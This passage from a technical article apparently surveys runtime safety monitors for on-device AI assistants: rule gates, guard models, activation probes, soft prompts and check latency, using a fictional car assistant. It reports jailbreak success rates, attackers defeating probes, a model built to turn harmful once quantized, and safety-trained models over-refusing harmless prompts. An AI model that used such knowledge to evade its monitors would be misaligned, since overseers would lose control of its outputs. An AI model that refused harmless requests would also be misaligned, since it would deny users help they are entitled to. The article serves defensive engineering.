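| Set route | One entry from the offline map | The route is at least 20 km shorter than the car's remaining range |
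| Draft message | One entry from the contact list, then up to 300 characters | No links and no number longer than six digits |
| Send message | Nothing else | The state machine is in the state "confirmed" |

The send command contains no text. The monitor stores a copy of the draft and sends that copy, so the main model can't change the text after the driver has approved it. The state machine has four states and five kinds of event.

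| State | A new draft passes | The car finishes reading the draft aloud | The driver says yes | The model writes "send" | The driver says no, or a minute passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | Drafted | Empty | Empty | Refuse | Empty |
| Drafted | Drafted | Heard | Drafted | Refuse | Empty |
| Heard | Drafted | Heard | Confirmed | Refuse | Empty |
| Confirmed | Drafted | Confirmed | Confirmed | Send, then empty | Empty |

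The property to prove is that whenever the machine is in "confirmed", the driver has heard the stored text to the end and then said yes. It holds at the start, when the machine is empty, and an engineer can check by hand that none of the table's 20 entries breaks it. But a new draft has to stop any reading in progress. Otherwise the end of the old reading would mark the new draft as heard, even though the table would still look correct.

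Suppose the driver says, "Tell Maya I'll be ten minutes late." The main model writes a draft command with Maya's entry and a short text. The command has the right form, the contact exists and the text has no link, so the monitor stores the draft and the machine moves to "drafted". The car reads the message aloud, the driver says yes, and the machine moves through "heard" to "confirmed". When the model writes the send command, the switch releases the message.

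Now suppose she says, "Tell Dan I quit. No, wait, don't." The model misses the second half and writes a draft followed immediately by a send command. Both are well formed, and Dan is in the contact list. But the machine is still in the "drafted" state, so the monitor blocks the send command and the switch passes control to the fallback.

The rules leave several gaps. The driver can set the cabin to 28 degrees and then get out, leaving the dog inside with the heating on, because the seat condition applies only when she gives the command. She may also have two contacts called Dan, and the rules don't determine which one she means. *Preventing Premature Commitment in Coding Agents with an Evidence-Conditioned Execution Layer* (2026) makes the same point about software that edits programs. It notes that an edit can satisfy every policy and ordering requirement even though the agent has not established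 that any change is needed.

The spoken yes is the weakest part, because it could come from a passenger or the radio. *From Acoustic Sensing to Physical Actions* (Wang, Kang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of voice agents in cars, homes and robots, points out that hearing an instruction doesn't establish where it came from or whether the speaker had the authority to give it. A button on the steering wheel would be better evidence that the driver agreed.

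Whatever the signal, it must not come from the main model. In Kamath and colleagues' tests, the agent itself calls a special tool to record the user's approval, so an agent that misheard the user could satisfy the confirmation rule when the user had not confirmed. In the car, a separate recogniser that listens only for yes and no should produce the signal.

### What gates have achieved in tests

Rule gates reliably stop forbidden actions. On a customer service benchmark, the compact agents in *LEANGUARD* executed at least 33 calls that the policy forbids when they had no gate, and none when they had one. *Soteria* reports no violations in five runs of a similar airline test.

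Kamath and colleagues compared several kinds of gate. The smallest model they tested, with 8 billion parameters, comes closest to one that could run on a device. In the shop tasks, this model followed the policy in 23% of cases with no gate, 69% with a guard model, 86% with AgentSpec's rules and 100% with Agent-C.

A perfect score here mainly confirms that the enforcement works, because the score counts violations of the formal policy that the gate enforces. A mistake like the one about gift cards would not affect the score.

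The effect on task completion is less clear. Agent-C raised the share of shop tasks that the 8-billion-parameter model completed within policy from 11% to 42%. When the model writes a call that would break a rule, the gate makes it back up and generate a different one. *LEANGUARD*, however, found no significant change in task success, and *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) found no significant effect from the gates it measured. *Soteria* completed 60% of airline tasks with up to eight attempts at a plan and about 51% with three. A slow device has time for only a few attempts, so the 51% figure is probably more relevant.

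In AgentSpec, rules that stop a household robot from doing dangerous tasks also stop it from doing some safe ones. Each rule names an event that triggers it, a condition to check and a response. When the robot is about to pour something, for example, one rule checks whether the target is on a list of objects that may get wet, and stops the robot if it isn't. That rule alone covered 96 dangerous scenarios. The robot had completed up to 79% of the dangerous tasks in some categories, but with the rules it completed none in any category. Its success rate on safe tasks fell only slightly, from 58.6% to 54.3%, but Wang, Poskitt and Sun wrote the rules from detailed descriptions of the same kinds of risk, so the rules were unlikely to miss many dangerous tasks.

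Generic rules do worse than rules written for a particular task. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) cites a study in which generic temporal rules raised an alarm on 29.3% of harmless runs. Drivers would soon turn off a car assistant that raised false alarms this often.

In *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) argue that no single gate can cover everything, because the information needed for different checks becomes available at different times. A system can compare a plan with the user's instructions before it senses its surroundings, but it can judge the surroundings only from current sensor data, and a machine's motion only while the machine moves. They propose a separate gate for each stage. If each of the three gates fails in at most 1% of cases, the whole system fails in at most 3%. For the car assistant,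 one early gate may be enough for a message, but a route that was fine at departure must be checked again when a road closes.

CaMeLoT checks an agent's whole plan against temporal rules before the first step. *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) points out that if the agent later changes the plan, the original approval no longer covers it.

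### Letting a language model write the rules

Writing rules by hand is slow, so several groups have had a language model do it. Wang, Poskitt and Sun gave OpenAI's o1 model a tenth of their scenarios as examples, and the rules it wrote caught 87% of the risky programs in the rest. As is typical of lists, the rules protected the sensitive files named in the examples but not similar ones. A rule against heating unsuitable objects did not cover a kettle full of wine, while a rule against dangerous pouring banned all pouring, including watering the plants. A person who reads the rules before the product ships can find such errors.

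RoboGuard, presented in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025), writes new rules while the robot is working. A language model takes a few general rules, such as not harming anyone, and a map of the robot's surroundings, and turns them into a temporal logic formula for that place. The model doesn't receive the user's prompts, so a malicious user can't manipulate it directly. Ordinary software then builds a finite-state machine from the formula and runs the robot's plan through it. If the plan doesn't end in an accepted state, the system replaces it with one that satisfies the formula.

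In simulation, attacks meant to make the robot cause harm succeeded 92.3% of the time without RoboGuard and 2.3% with it. Even when the attacker could see the guard's internal state, only 5.2% of attacks succeeded, and the robot still completed every safe task. Ravichandran and colleagues proved that the second stage always enforces the formula it receives. The remaining failures came from wrong or missing formulas, for example when the language model had to identify a hammer as a possible weapon. Without the model's step-by-step reasoning, the success rate of attacks rose from 4.3% to 12.8% in one set of environments.

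RoboGuard is probably the best demonstration that a proved gate can be combined with rules that depend on context. But its language model was GPT-4o, which runs on servers, and each check used about 4,300 tokens. The phone that Shekar and colleagues tested would need about a minute to process that many tokens, even with a model under a billion parameters, so on a small device the rules for each context have to be prepared in advance.

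Ferrando recommends a strict division in which language models may suggest rules and predict what will happen next, but formal methods are used to build and enforce the monitors. If a prediction is unreliable, the monitor ignores it and uses what it has observed. GURU divides the work similarly. Language models translate what the user wants into typed records, and the rules engine can block an action, call a fallback or escalate to a person, depending on how serious the violation is. Grosvenor and colleagues report that removing the rules lowered a quality measure for simulation grids around aircraft from 98% to 85%. This drop shows that the rules are useful in aerodynamics, but it doesn't measure how many dangerous actions they stop.

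*ADMITBench* has no results for any model yet, but its design has a good rule for permission tables. The benchmark gives a model one of three levels of authority: to advise, to propose actions for a person to approve, or to act within fixed limits. The level can drop during an incident, such as when sensors become unreliable, but model output stating that stronger action is necessary can't raise it. A proposal that fails any hard check is rejected, however well it does on the others. The benchmark's verdicts are repeatable, but they depend on engineers describing the plant correctly.

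### Proofs about small neural classifiers

Free text has no permission table, so one option is to use a small neural classifier as the monitor and verify the classifier. Tools for verifying neural networks usually prove robustness, meaning that the network's answer stays the same if an input changes by no more than a fixed amount. For a photograph, the amount might be a slight change in the brightness of every pixel. The proof covers all such changes, including untested ones.

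Size is one obstacle to verifying language models. Exact tools work on small networks, such as the aircraft collision avoidance networks of 300 neurons each that Reluplex handled in 2017, but BERT, now considered a small language model, has about 110 million parameters. Faster tools calculate bounds instead of exact answers, but Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond Red-Teaming* that the errors accumulate from layer to layer until the bounds give almost no information.

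The bigger problem for a safety monitor is defining a "small change", because no simple measure of distance between texts follows their meaning. Changing one word turns "take two tablets" into "take ten tablets", while "a couple of pills is enough" gives the same advice as "take two tablets" without sharing a word with it. Robustness also doesn't guarantee correctness, since a classifier that labels everything safe is perfectly robust.

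Kezins and colleagues avoid the distance problem by working inside the classifier. Just before its final step, a classifier has turned the text into a list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings tend to have similar lists. They took the lists for 10,000 texts labelled as harmful and drew a box around them, with a lowest and highest value for each number. The final step multiplies each number by a weight, adds everything up and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1. The lowest total anywhere in the box is therefore easy to find:

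*z*ₘᵢₙ = Σ min(*wᵢlᵢ*, *wᵢuᵢ*) + *b*,

where *wᵢ* is a weight, *lᵢ* and *uᵢ* are the ends of the box in that direction, and *b* is a constant. Take two numbers with weights 2 and −1 and *b* = 0. If the first lies between 1 and 3 and the second between 0 and 1.5, the lowest total is 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, which converts to a score of 0.62. With an alarm threshold of 0.5, the classifier provably flags every point in the box. With a threshold of 0.8, it doesn't.

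Classifiers built from BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B all failed this verification with every arrangement of boxes. The Llama classifier had caught all 100 harmful texts in an ordinary test, but some of the 10,000 texts used to draw the boxes scored as low as 0.002 to 0.070, far below every alarm threshold. The two results are consistent, because a perfect score on 100 examples is compatible with a miss rate of up to 3%, or 300 misses in 10,000.

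A single missed text inside a box makes the proof fail, so a failure doesn't show that the classifier misses many texts. A box can also contain points that no sentence would produce, and Kezins and colleagues can't turn a point back into text to check. A pass would have covered only the kinds of harm in the examples, and the single box for the Llama classifier contained only 23% of new harmful texts. It would also have covered only the classifier's last step, not the millions of weights that turn a sentence into numbers, where any misreading of its meaning would happen.

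Verifying a small network makes more sense when its input is a physical measurement. If the car uses such a network to decide from pressure sensors whether somebody is in the driver's seat, a 2% change in the readings has a clear meaning, and a proof that it can't change the network's answer would support the climate rule.

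## Learned monitors and how small they can be

Suppose the driver asks about taking a second antihistamine, and the main model drafts, "One more is fine, it will have worn off by tonight." This answer is dangerous because some antihistamines make people drowsy and she is about to drive. A permission table can't catch it, and none of its words belongs on a list of forbidden phrases. A monitor has to relate the draft to her question to catch the danger, and engineers train such monitors on labelled examples.

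In *LiteLMGuard*, Nakka, Dani and colleagues (2025) first tried keyword rules for a phone filter, but ran into the usual limits of such lists and turned to neural networks. Learning which words are suspicious isn't enough either. In *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification*, da Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier that weighs only short sequences of words and letters. It stopped 25.2% of a set of harmless prompts, many of which looked harmful on the surface, while a guard model with 8 billion parameters stopped 4.8%.

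Device makers can choose from four designs. A compact text classifier is a small neural network that reads a text and outputs a score. A guard model is usually a language model trained to answer with a verdict such as "safe" or "unsafe". A probe reads the main model's activations, which are the lists of numbers that represent each token inside the model. Engineers can also train the main model to refuse, instead of adding a separate monitor.

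The memory figures below are for the fictional car assistant, whose main model takes 1.5 GB. They are based on 8 bits per weight for the classifiers, 4 for the guards and 16 for the rest.

| Design | Parameters | Extra memory | What it reads | When the main model changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compact text classifier | 4 to 66 million | 4 to 66 MB | Text | It runs as before |
| Guard model | 0.5 to 8 billion | 0.25 to 4 GB | Text | It runs as before |
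| Probe | A few thousand | About 6 KB | The main model's activations | Engineers must fit it again |
| Safety trained into the main model | None, or a few hundred thousand | Under 1 MB | Nothing, since there is no separate check | Engineers must train it again |

### What each monitor costs to run

Guan, Chen and Pan (2026), in *When Do Model Internals Help?*, give formulas for the extra arithmetic that a monitor needs. A text monitor with *P* parameters that reads *L* tokens needs about

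2*PL* operations,

because each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token. A mean probe averages the activations over all the tokens and then computes a weighted sum of the result. If the main model represents each token with *H* numbers, this takes

*LH* + 2*H* operations,

of which *LH* are for the average and 2*H* for the weighted sum.

If the driver's question and the recent conversation take up 100 tokens and the answer takes up 60, *L* is 160. A guard with 1 billion parameters needs 2 × 1,000,000,000 × 160 = 320 billion operations to read them. If *H* is 3,072, a mean probe needs 160 × 3,072 + 2 × 3,072 = 497,664 operations. The guard does about 640,000 times as much arithmetic as the probe.

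The probe takes little computation because it uses activations that the main model already computed to write its answer. If the device had to run the text through a second language model to get activations, the probe would take as much computation as a guard the same size as that second model.

At 4 bits per weight, the 1-billion-parameter guard takes 0.5 GB, a quarter of the 2 GB the two models need together. The car might have room for that. An 8-billion-parameter guard would take 4 GB, more than twice as much as the model it checks.

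The formula for text monitors can underestimate the computation they need. Many guard models process a list of hazards before the text, and a 300-token list would nearly triple *L*. Because the list never changes, the device can store the intermediate results for it and avoid most of the extra computation. Even without a list, the phone that Shekar and colleagues tested would need over two seconds to process 160 tokens with a 0.8-billion-parameter model.

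### How accuracy changes with size

Several developers have trained the same guard at several sizes, which lets readers compare sizes without also comparing training methods. The usual score is F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and combines the share of harmful texts that a guard catches with the share of its alarms that are correct.

The Qwen team at Alibaba released guards with 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters. According to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), they scored 88.1, 89.3 and 90.0 on English prompts. The largest guard has thirteen times as many parameters as the smallest but scored less than two points higher. On answers, which matter more for the car, the 0.6-billion-parameter guard scored 82.0 and the 4-billion-parameter one 83.7. ShieldGemma, an older guard with 27 billion parameters, scored only 70.0 on the prompts and 65.9 on the answers.

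The Qwen guards have a strict and a loose setting, and the averages use whichever did better on each benchmark. A car maker has to pick one setting in advance. With the strict setting throughout, the smallest guard averages 84.7 on prompts and the largest 86.2. The gap between sizes is still small, but two non-Qwen guards with 7 billion parameters now score higher than the smallest Qwen guard.

Small guards in other families also compete with larger ones. In tests of *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026), the 0.6-billion-parameter version ranked second on prompts, behind the 8-billion-parameter version and ahead of several guards with 4 billion. *UniGuard* (2026) reports marginal gains from increasing the size from 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and no consistent gain from 4 to 8 billion. It attributes most of its guards' ability to handle unfamiliar formats to how the training examples were structured. Training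 can also make a large difference between guards of the same size. The 4-billion-parameter version of *CHILLGuard* (2026), a family of guards for Chinese, scored 89 on CHILLGuard's own benchmark, while Qwen's 4-billion-parameter guard scored 76 with the strict setting.

The main drawback of shrinking a monitor below half a billion parameters is more false alarms. da Cruz Filho and colleagues had Llama Guard 3, an 8-billion-parameter guard from Meta, label about 97,000 prompts, then trained much smaller models to reproduce its labels. They tested all the models on 6,361 prompts with labels from other sources. The F1 scores below are averages over seven kinds of harm, on prompts with adversarial wording.

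| Monitor | Parameters | Harmless prompts stopped | F1 | Time per prompt on two desktop processor cores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, large | 8 billion | 4.8% | 58.8 | Seconds |
| Llama Guard 3, small | 1 billion | 11.5% | 59.8 | Seconds |
| Small language model | 0.5 billion | 3.8% | 56.8 | 179 ms (8-bit copy) |
| DistilBERT | 66 million | 10.3% | 61.8 | 28 ms |
| MiniLM | 22 million | 20.7% | 59.6 | 8 ms |
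| Simple convolutional network | 4 million | 20.8% | 50.2 | 0.3 ms |

F1 hardly changes between 22 million and 8 billion parameters, but MiniLM blocked four times as many harmless prompts as the large Llama Guard. At a false alarm rate of 20%, a driver who asks 20 harmless questions a day would get four needless refusals. Ordinary questions should trigger fewer, since the test over-represented harmless prompts that look suspicious. The 0.5-billion-parameter model had the fewest false alarms, fewer even than a Llama Guard twice its size.

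The miss rates are more worrying. The large Llama Guard let through 26% of the harmful prompts, the 0.5-billion-parameter model 29% and DistilBERT 23%. Harmful medical, legal and financial advice was among the hardest categories. The large Llama Guard and the 0.5-billion-parameter model both scored 42 on it and DistilBERT scored 31, though the test had only 76 such prompts. Da Cruz Filho and colleagues suspect that the categories are badly defined, because monitors of every size failed on the same ones. If so, a larger guard of the same kind wouldn't help much with the antihistamine question.

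Average scores can also hide a gap between small and large guards on difficult text. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) offers a 0.8-billion-parameter guard for quick checks on every request. It recommends the 4-billion-parameter version where a device can tolerate more delay and needs to catch more ambiguous or disguised requests.

No size in this range makes a guard reliable at applying a written rule. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a company that kept personal data for 400 days under a rule requiring deletion within 90. A guard correctly flags this case, but it also flags it when the researchers delete the rule or replace it with an unrelated one. Some guards never receive the rule. One that does cited the right clause in 91 to 95% of cases, but hardly changed its verdicts when the researchers replaced that clause with a permissive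 one.

The fast monitors in these tests, including probes, recognised scenarios that usually involve a violation, but did not work out whether the rule had been broken. A car maker who adds "never recommend a second dose before a drive" to a guard's instructions may therefore find that its verdicts stay the same. Models that reasoned step by step did better, but they have to generate text before reaching a verdict, which takes time on a small device.

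### Monitors on real phones

Most of these figures come from servers or desktop computers. Nakka and his co-authors tested their filter on three phones, a OnePlus 12, a Pixel 8 and a Samsung S21. The filter is a classifier with 15 million parameters, which take up about 30 MB at 16 bits per parameter, and it took about 135 milliseconds per prompt on average. A slightly larger classifier took 8 milliseconds on the desktop processor in the previous comparison. The software and prompts differed, but the gap suggests that desktop timings are unreliable for planning phone deployments.

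The filter was 97.75% accurate on test examples from its developers' own dataset, where it blocked 2.9% of the acceptable prompts. On two other sets, containing 170 harmful requests, it recognised about 94%, both when the requests were plain and when they were disguised with known jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training). Only ShieldGemma, which is more than 100 times larger, did better overall. Those two sets contain only harmful requests, so they can't be used to measure how often the filter raises false alarms.

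LiteLMGuard checks only the user's prompt, which is a serious gap for the car. The driver's question about antihistamines is reasonable, so the filter should let it through, and nothing would then check the answer.

The guards in *MobileGrail* (Zhang, Li and Chen, 2026) have the harder task of checking an agent that operates phone apps by tapping on the screen. Before each action, the guard receives the user's request, the current screen, up to three earlier steps and its own notes. The notes record what the user has authorised, which instructions came from the screen instead of the user, and what the agent has already done.

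In one example, the user asks the agent to send money to someone whose number is in a chat. The agent reads the number at step 2 but selects a different recipient at step 6. By then, the steps shown to the guard no longer include the chat, but the guard's notes still contain the number. Without its record of what the user had authorised, the guard intercepted 73.1% of violations instead of 82.8%, and interrupted 31.9% of harmless tasks instead of 20.5%.

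The best version has 2 billion parameters. At full precision, it intercepted 76.2% of violations and interrupted 15.7% of harmless tasks. Before training, it intercepted 64.5% and interrupted 75.7%, so training mainly reduced false alarms.

Zhang and his co-authors ran the phone-chip test on a Snapdragon 8 Elite, using 4-bit copies that had not gone through the last stage of training.

| Guard | Where it ran | Violations intercepted | Harmless tasks interrupted | Median time per action | Memory |
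|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion parameters, 4 bits | Phone chip | 71.4% | 14.3% | 4.70 s | 3.67 GiB |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google's servers | 95.5% | 7.6% | 5.11 s | None on the phone |

Quantization to 4 bits lowered the interception rate by at most 1.4 percentage points. But checking a task with 20 actions would still take about a minute and a half. The guard also used 3.67 GiB of memory, although the weights of a 2-billion-parameter model take only about 1 GB at 4 bits, so a designer can't estimate a guard's memory needs from its weights alone. It would not have fitted into the memory that Shekar and colleagues found free on their phone, even if the agent took up none of it. A version with 1.6 billion parameters used only 1.10 GiB, but it took 5.64 seconds and intercepted 58 to 59% of violations at full precision.

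The guard still helped in a live test with 110 tasks. It reduced fully successful attacks from 13 to 3 and raised completed tasks from 48 to 58, because the agent could carry on after a block. But that agent had 27 billion parameters, far too many for a phone.

The gap between small guards and larger models is much wider here than on single prompts. Size was not Gemini's only advantage, since it also had longer instructions with rules for each app and served as the teacher model for the small guards. Still, size probably matters more when a verdict depends on events many steps earlier. In the car, checking one spoken answer is closer to the single-prompt tests, while checking a long conversation is closer to Zhang and colleagues' task.

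### A probe compared with a guard model

The probe's advantage under the formulas is so large that it would be attractive even if it were much less accurate. To test how much less accurate it is, Guan and his co-authors used two known jailbreaks on a main model with 32 billion parameters and had another language model label the answers as harmful or safe. They then compared several monitors, including Qwen3Guard-Stream, a 4-billion-parameter guard that scores text while the main model is still writing it.

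The best probe overall was a rolling probe, which gives each token a score, averages the scores over every stretch of 16 tokens, and uses the highest average. A short harmful passage therefore stands out even in a long, mostly harmless answer, whereas a mean probe would dilute it.

| Measure | Qwen3Guard-Stream | Rolling probe |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC on complete answers | 0.996 | 0.971 |
| Harmful answers caught during writing | 94.8% | 91.3% |
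| Safe answers stopped during writing | 5.8% | 1.7% |
| Extra operations per exchange | 3.42 trillion | 4.53 million |

AUROC is the chance that the monitor gives a randomly chosen harmful answer a higher score than a randomly chosen safe one. The guard has a higher AUROC and catches slightly more, but it needs about 760,000 times as much arithmetic.

The probe's lower false alarm rate is limited evidence because it reflects three false alarms against the guard's ten, out of 172 safe answers in that part of the test. On complete answers, the probe had the higher rate, stopping 12.2% of safe answers compared with the guard's 5.6%, when thresholds were meant to stop 5%. The researchers had only 51 safe answers for setting those thresholds, and even fewer for setting the ones used in the test during writing. A manufacturer would need many more safe answers to predict how often a probe will interrupt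 its customers.

The main model's size is a bigger limitation for phones and cars. It has more than ten times as many parameters as the car assistant's model, and a smaller model may not represent harm as clearly. The jailbreaks were also standard ones, and nobody adapted them to get past the monitors.

Sadhu and co-authors fitted a very simple probe to a model with 1 billion parameters to detect violations of regulations. Its AUROC was 0.952 on the kind of text they had used to fit it, but averaged 0.728 on kinds they had left out, no better than a classifier based only on word weights. This suggests that a probe on a small model can work well on the kind of text it was fitted on, but a car maker would have to fit it on the sort of conversations people have in cars.

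### Safety trained into the main model

Running no monitor takes the least computing power. Nearly all commercial language models already have some safety training, and more of it might replace a separate monitor.

One common method is direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of answers to train a model to favor the better answer in each pair. Guan and his co-authors applied it to three models, the smallest of which had 1.5 billion parameters. A jailbreak that asks the model to play an amoral character worked on this smallest model 83.3% of the time before DPO and 1.3% of the time after. The researchers then trained the model further on 20,000 ordinary, harmless examples, as a manufacturer might do to improve its product, and the jailbreak worked 41.0% of the time.

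The safety training also made the small model overcautious. After DPO but before the further training, it refused 69.2% of a set of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, up from 47.6% before DPO. A monitor that blocked flagged answers recovered much of the safety that a 14-billion-parameter model lost after similar further training, which supports using both safety training and a monitor.

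Alfarra, Pinneri and colleagues at Qualcomm (2026) designed another method for small devices in *Distilling Safe LLM Systems via Soft Prompts for On Device Settings*. They start from a main model paired with a guard, with a fixed refusal as the fallback. Adding a guard of the same size to a main model of about 1 billion parameters doubles the memory and raises the arithmetic from 2.1 to 4.6 billion operations per token.

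They then train a soft prompt that makes the main model imitate the pair, without changing the model's weights. A language model turns each token of a prompt into a list of numbers before processing it. A soft prompt is a set of extra lists in the same format that don't correspond to words. Training adjusts these numbers until the main model gives its usual answer when the guard would have approved it, and the refusal when the guard would have objected. The device then puts the soft prompt in front of every request and no longer needs the guard.

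With 100 such lists of 3,072 numbers each, the car assistant would need about 0.6 MB more. In Qualcomm's tests, the method added less than 1% to the memory and less than 10% to the arithmetic for the larger models.

Alfarra and his co-authors also prove a bound on how much the imitation can differ from the original pair. It uses the total variation distance *D*, which is 0 if two systems give each answer with the same probability and 1 if they never give the same answer. The average of any score between −1 and 1 can differ between the two systems by at most 2*D*, or 0.1 if *D* is 0.05. But *D* depends on the prompt. Training makes it small on the training prompts, and the proof doesn't guarantee that it stays small on a prompt designed by an attacker. The bound also compares the imitation with the guarded pair, so the main model learns the guard's mistakes too.

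The soft prompts improved measured safety less than a guard did. On a benchmark of harmful requests, the guard raised the share of safe responses from a 1-billion-parameter model from 71% to 99%. The soft prompts improved safety by 20% for two models with 2 and 3 billion parameters, and by a little over 5% on a collection of jailbreaks. A larger guard from the same family as the teacher judged all the responses, so it may make the same errors as the teacher. On a phone, the soft prompts lowered the score on school mathematics problems from 52.5 to 48.5 and the score on following instructions from 68.9 to 65.4.

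For runtime assurance, there is a more basic problem than these scores. Alfarra and colleagues save the computing resources a separate monitor would use by removing it and relying on the main model to write a refusal, which it may not do. The switch then has no independent signal to act on, and nothing else checks a prompt that fools the main model. This removes the main advantage of Simplex, which is that nobody has to trust the main component.

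A designer can't count soft prompts as the monitor, but can use them to help the main model write fewer unsafe drafts. The system then triggers the fallback less often, and the monitor has fewer unsafe drafts to miss.

### What a probe shares with the main model

This objection still partly applies to a probe. A probe has its own weights, and the main model can't override its score, but it computes that score only from numbers that the unverified main model produces. An input that distorts those numbers can make the main model and the probe fail together, which is a common-cause failure.

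Guan and his co-authors found that probes can be sensitive to changes of this sort. They ran answers written by two smaller models through the 32-billion-parameter model and applied the probes to its activations, so only the text was different. The mean probe's AUROC fell from 0.982 to 0.844 for one smaller model and 0.784 for the other. The rolling probe did better, at 0.962 and 0.887, but Qwen3Guard scored higher in both cases, at 0.978 and 0.916.

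Updating the main model changes its activations. A probe is a list of weights for particular activations, and after an update those activations may represent something else. A manufacturer that relies on a probe therefore loses the freedom, offered by Wan and colleagues' bound, to replace the main model.

Sadhu and colleagues needed only ten labelled pairs of texts to fit a probe for each kind of material, whereas the guard models they compared it with had needed thousands. But choosing a threshold and measuring the miss rate takes far more examples than fitting the probe. When they applied a threshold chosen on one kind of text to another, the false alarm rate rose to between 77 and 94%. They also showed that an attacker with full access to the model and the probe could cancel the probe's benefit. Such access is realistic on a phone, because an attacker can buy one and study its files, though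 this applies to guard models too.

Independence matters even more in a case that Nakka and colleagues describe, in which someone publishes a free model that behaves well at full precision but gives harmful answers once a user quantizes it for a phone. They conclude that the safety check must be independent of the model. A car maker that trains its own main model has less reason to fear sabotage, so its main risk is that someone updates the model in good faith but doesn't train a new probe for it.

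These are good reasons not to rely on a probe alone, but it is still worth including because it takes up only 6 KB and runs in almost no time. If the probe can stop an answer but never approve one, adding it to a text monitor can't increase the number of misses. Suppose a compact classifier misses 25% of harmful answers and a probe misses 10%. If their errors are independent, only 2.5% get past both. If the classifier also misses everything that the probe misses, 10% get past both, which is still fewer than with the classifier alone. Adding the probe also produces more false alarms, because either monitor can raise one.

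Many proposed systems give the probe more authority than this. Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Linear Probes* that a guard model which runs on every request wastes most of its computation, because most requests are harmless. They cite systems in which a probe scores every request and a guard model runs only when the score is inconclusive. Their own design uses the main model's activations instead of a separate guard. It starts with an ordinary probe and adds terms that capture how the activations combine, but only while the estimated probability of harm remains in a middle range such as 10 to 90%. On models with 3 to 30 billion parameters, this was about as accurate as computing every term every time, and it took little more computation than the simple probe.

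On a small device, this kind of sequence saves time and battery power, but the guard takes up memory even when it isn't running. The guard also never checks the answers that the probe confidently clears, so the system misses every harmful answer among them, however good the guard is.

For the car, a guard with 0.6 billion parameters looks like the best compromise. It would take 0.3 GB, a fifth of the main model's memory, and it would keep running when the manufacturer updates the main model, although its miss rate would need measuring again. A probe beside it could add alarms with almost no extra computation. Neither is good enough to decide whether a particular driver can safely take a second tablet. Recognising that a question is about medicine is probably easier for them, and the designers could send every such question to the fallback.

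## Checking text in time on a slow chip

Even if every medical question goes to the fallback, the monitor must still check all the other answers before the release point. This takes a few hundredths of a second in a data centre. On a phone or in a car, the checks together can take longer than writing the answer, so designers have to decide when the monitor checks the text and how long the user waits.

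### Three schedules and a holding buffer

The simplest schedule is to check the response once it is complete. The monitor reads it once, with the full context, and the user sees and hears nothing until both the main model and the monitor have finished. Some products avoid the wait by showing the text as the model writes it and checking it afterwards, but that check comes after the release point, so it can't keep the text from the user.

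If the monitor checks after each sentence, the user waits for only one sentence and one check before the first words appear, but the monitor has to judge each sentence without the ones that follow. If it checks after each token, there is almost no wait before the first word, but the monitor runs 160 times for a 160-token answer, mostly on fragments such as "You can take" that could continue in many ways.

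The monitor always checks the whole command, because the car can't carry out half of one. Checking it against the rules takes microseconds.

Checking by sentence requires a holding buffer, a small area of memory between the main model and the screen or loudspeaker. Each time the main model finishes writing a sentence into the buffer, the monitor checks the answer so far while the main model writes the next sentence. If the answer passes, the switch releases the checked sentence. Otherwise, it discards everything still in the buffer and hands over to the fallback. Under the no-bypass rule, the main model must have no other route to the screen or loudspeaker.

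### How long the user waits

*SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a guard with 4 billion parameters built around such a buffer, and gives formulas for the time until the user has the complete answer. In these formulas, the answer has *N* tokens in *M* sentences, the main model writes *v* tokens a second, and each check takes *D* seconds.

- After the whole response: *N*/*v* + *D*
- After each sentence, with the main model pausing during checks: *N*/*v* + *MD*
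- After each sentence, with the main model writing on during checks: *N*/*v* + (*M* − 1)Δ + *D*, where Δ = max(0, *D* − *N*/(*Mv*))

The term *N*/(*Mv*) is the time the main model takes to write one sentence. If a check takes less time, Δ is zero and only the last check adds to the wait. If a check takes longer, the monitor falls a further Δ behind with each sentence.

The average answer in their test had 160 tokens in 16 sentences. The car assistant writes 20 tokens a second, so it would take 8 seconds to write that answer, or half a second per sentence. A check took 36 milliseconds in the test, and the table compares this with an assumed 0.8 seconds per check on a small device.

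| Schedule | Whole answer, 36 ms checks | First sentence, 36 ms checks | Whole answer, 0.8 s checks | First sentence, 0.8 s checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the whole response | 8.04 s | 8.04 s | 8.8 s | 8.8 s |
| After each sentence, pausing | 8.58 s | 0.54 s | 20.8 s | 1.3 s |
| After each sentence, overlapped | 8.04 s | 0.54 s | 13.3 s | 1.3 s |

The overlapped schedule is clearly the best when checks are fast. When they are slow, each check takes 0.3 seconds longer than the model takes to write a sentence, so the monitor falls 15 × 0.3 = 4.5 seconds behind, and the last check adds another 0.8 seconds.

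Checking longer pieces of text would remove this backlog. If the monitor checked 20 tokens at a time and each check still took 0.8 seconds, the main model would take one second to write each piece, so each check would finish before the next piece was ready. The whole answer would take 8.8 seconds again, but the first words would arrive after 1.8 seconds instead of 1.3.

Whether 0.8 seconds is realistic depends on whether the guard rereads earlier text at each check. The phone that Shekar and colleagues tested can read 50 to 60 tokens in that time. A guard that rereads everything would need longer than 0.8 seconds from about the sixth sentence on, even without the user's question. Over 16 checks it would read 10 + 20 + … + 160 = 1,360 tokens, which would take that phone about 20 seconds. A guard that keeps its intermediate results reads only the ten new tokens each time, in about 0.15 seconds.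 On a small device, keeping these results probably matters more than which of two similarly accurate guards is used.

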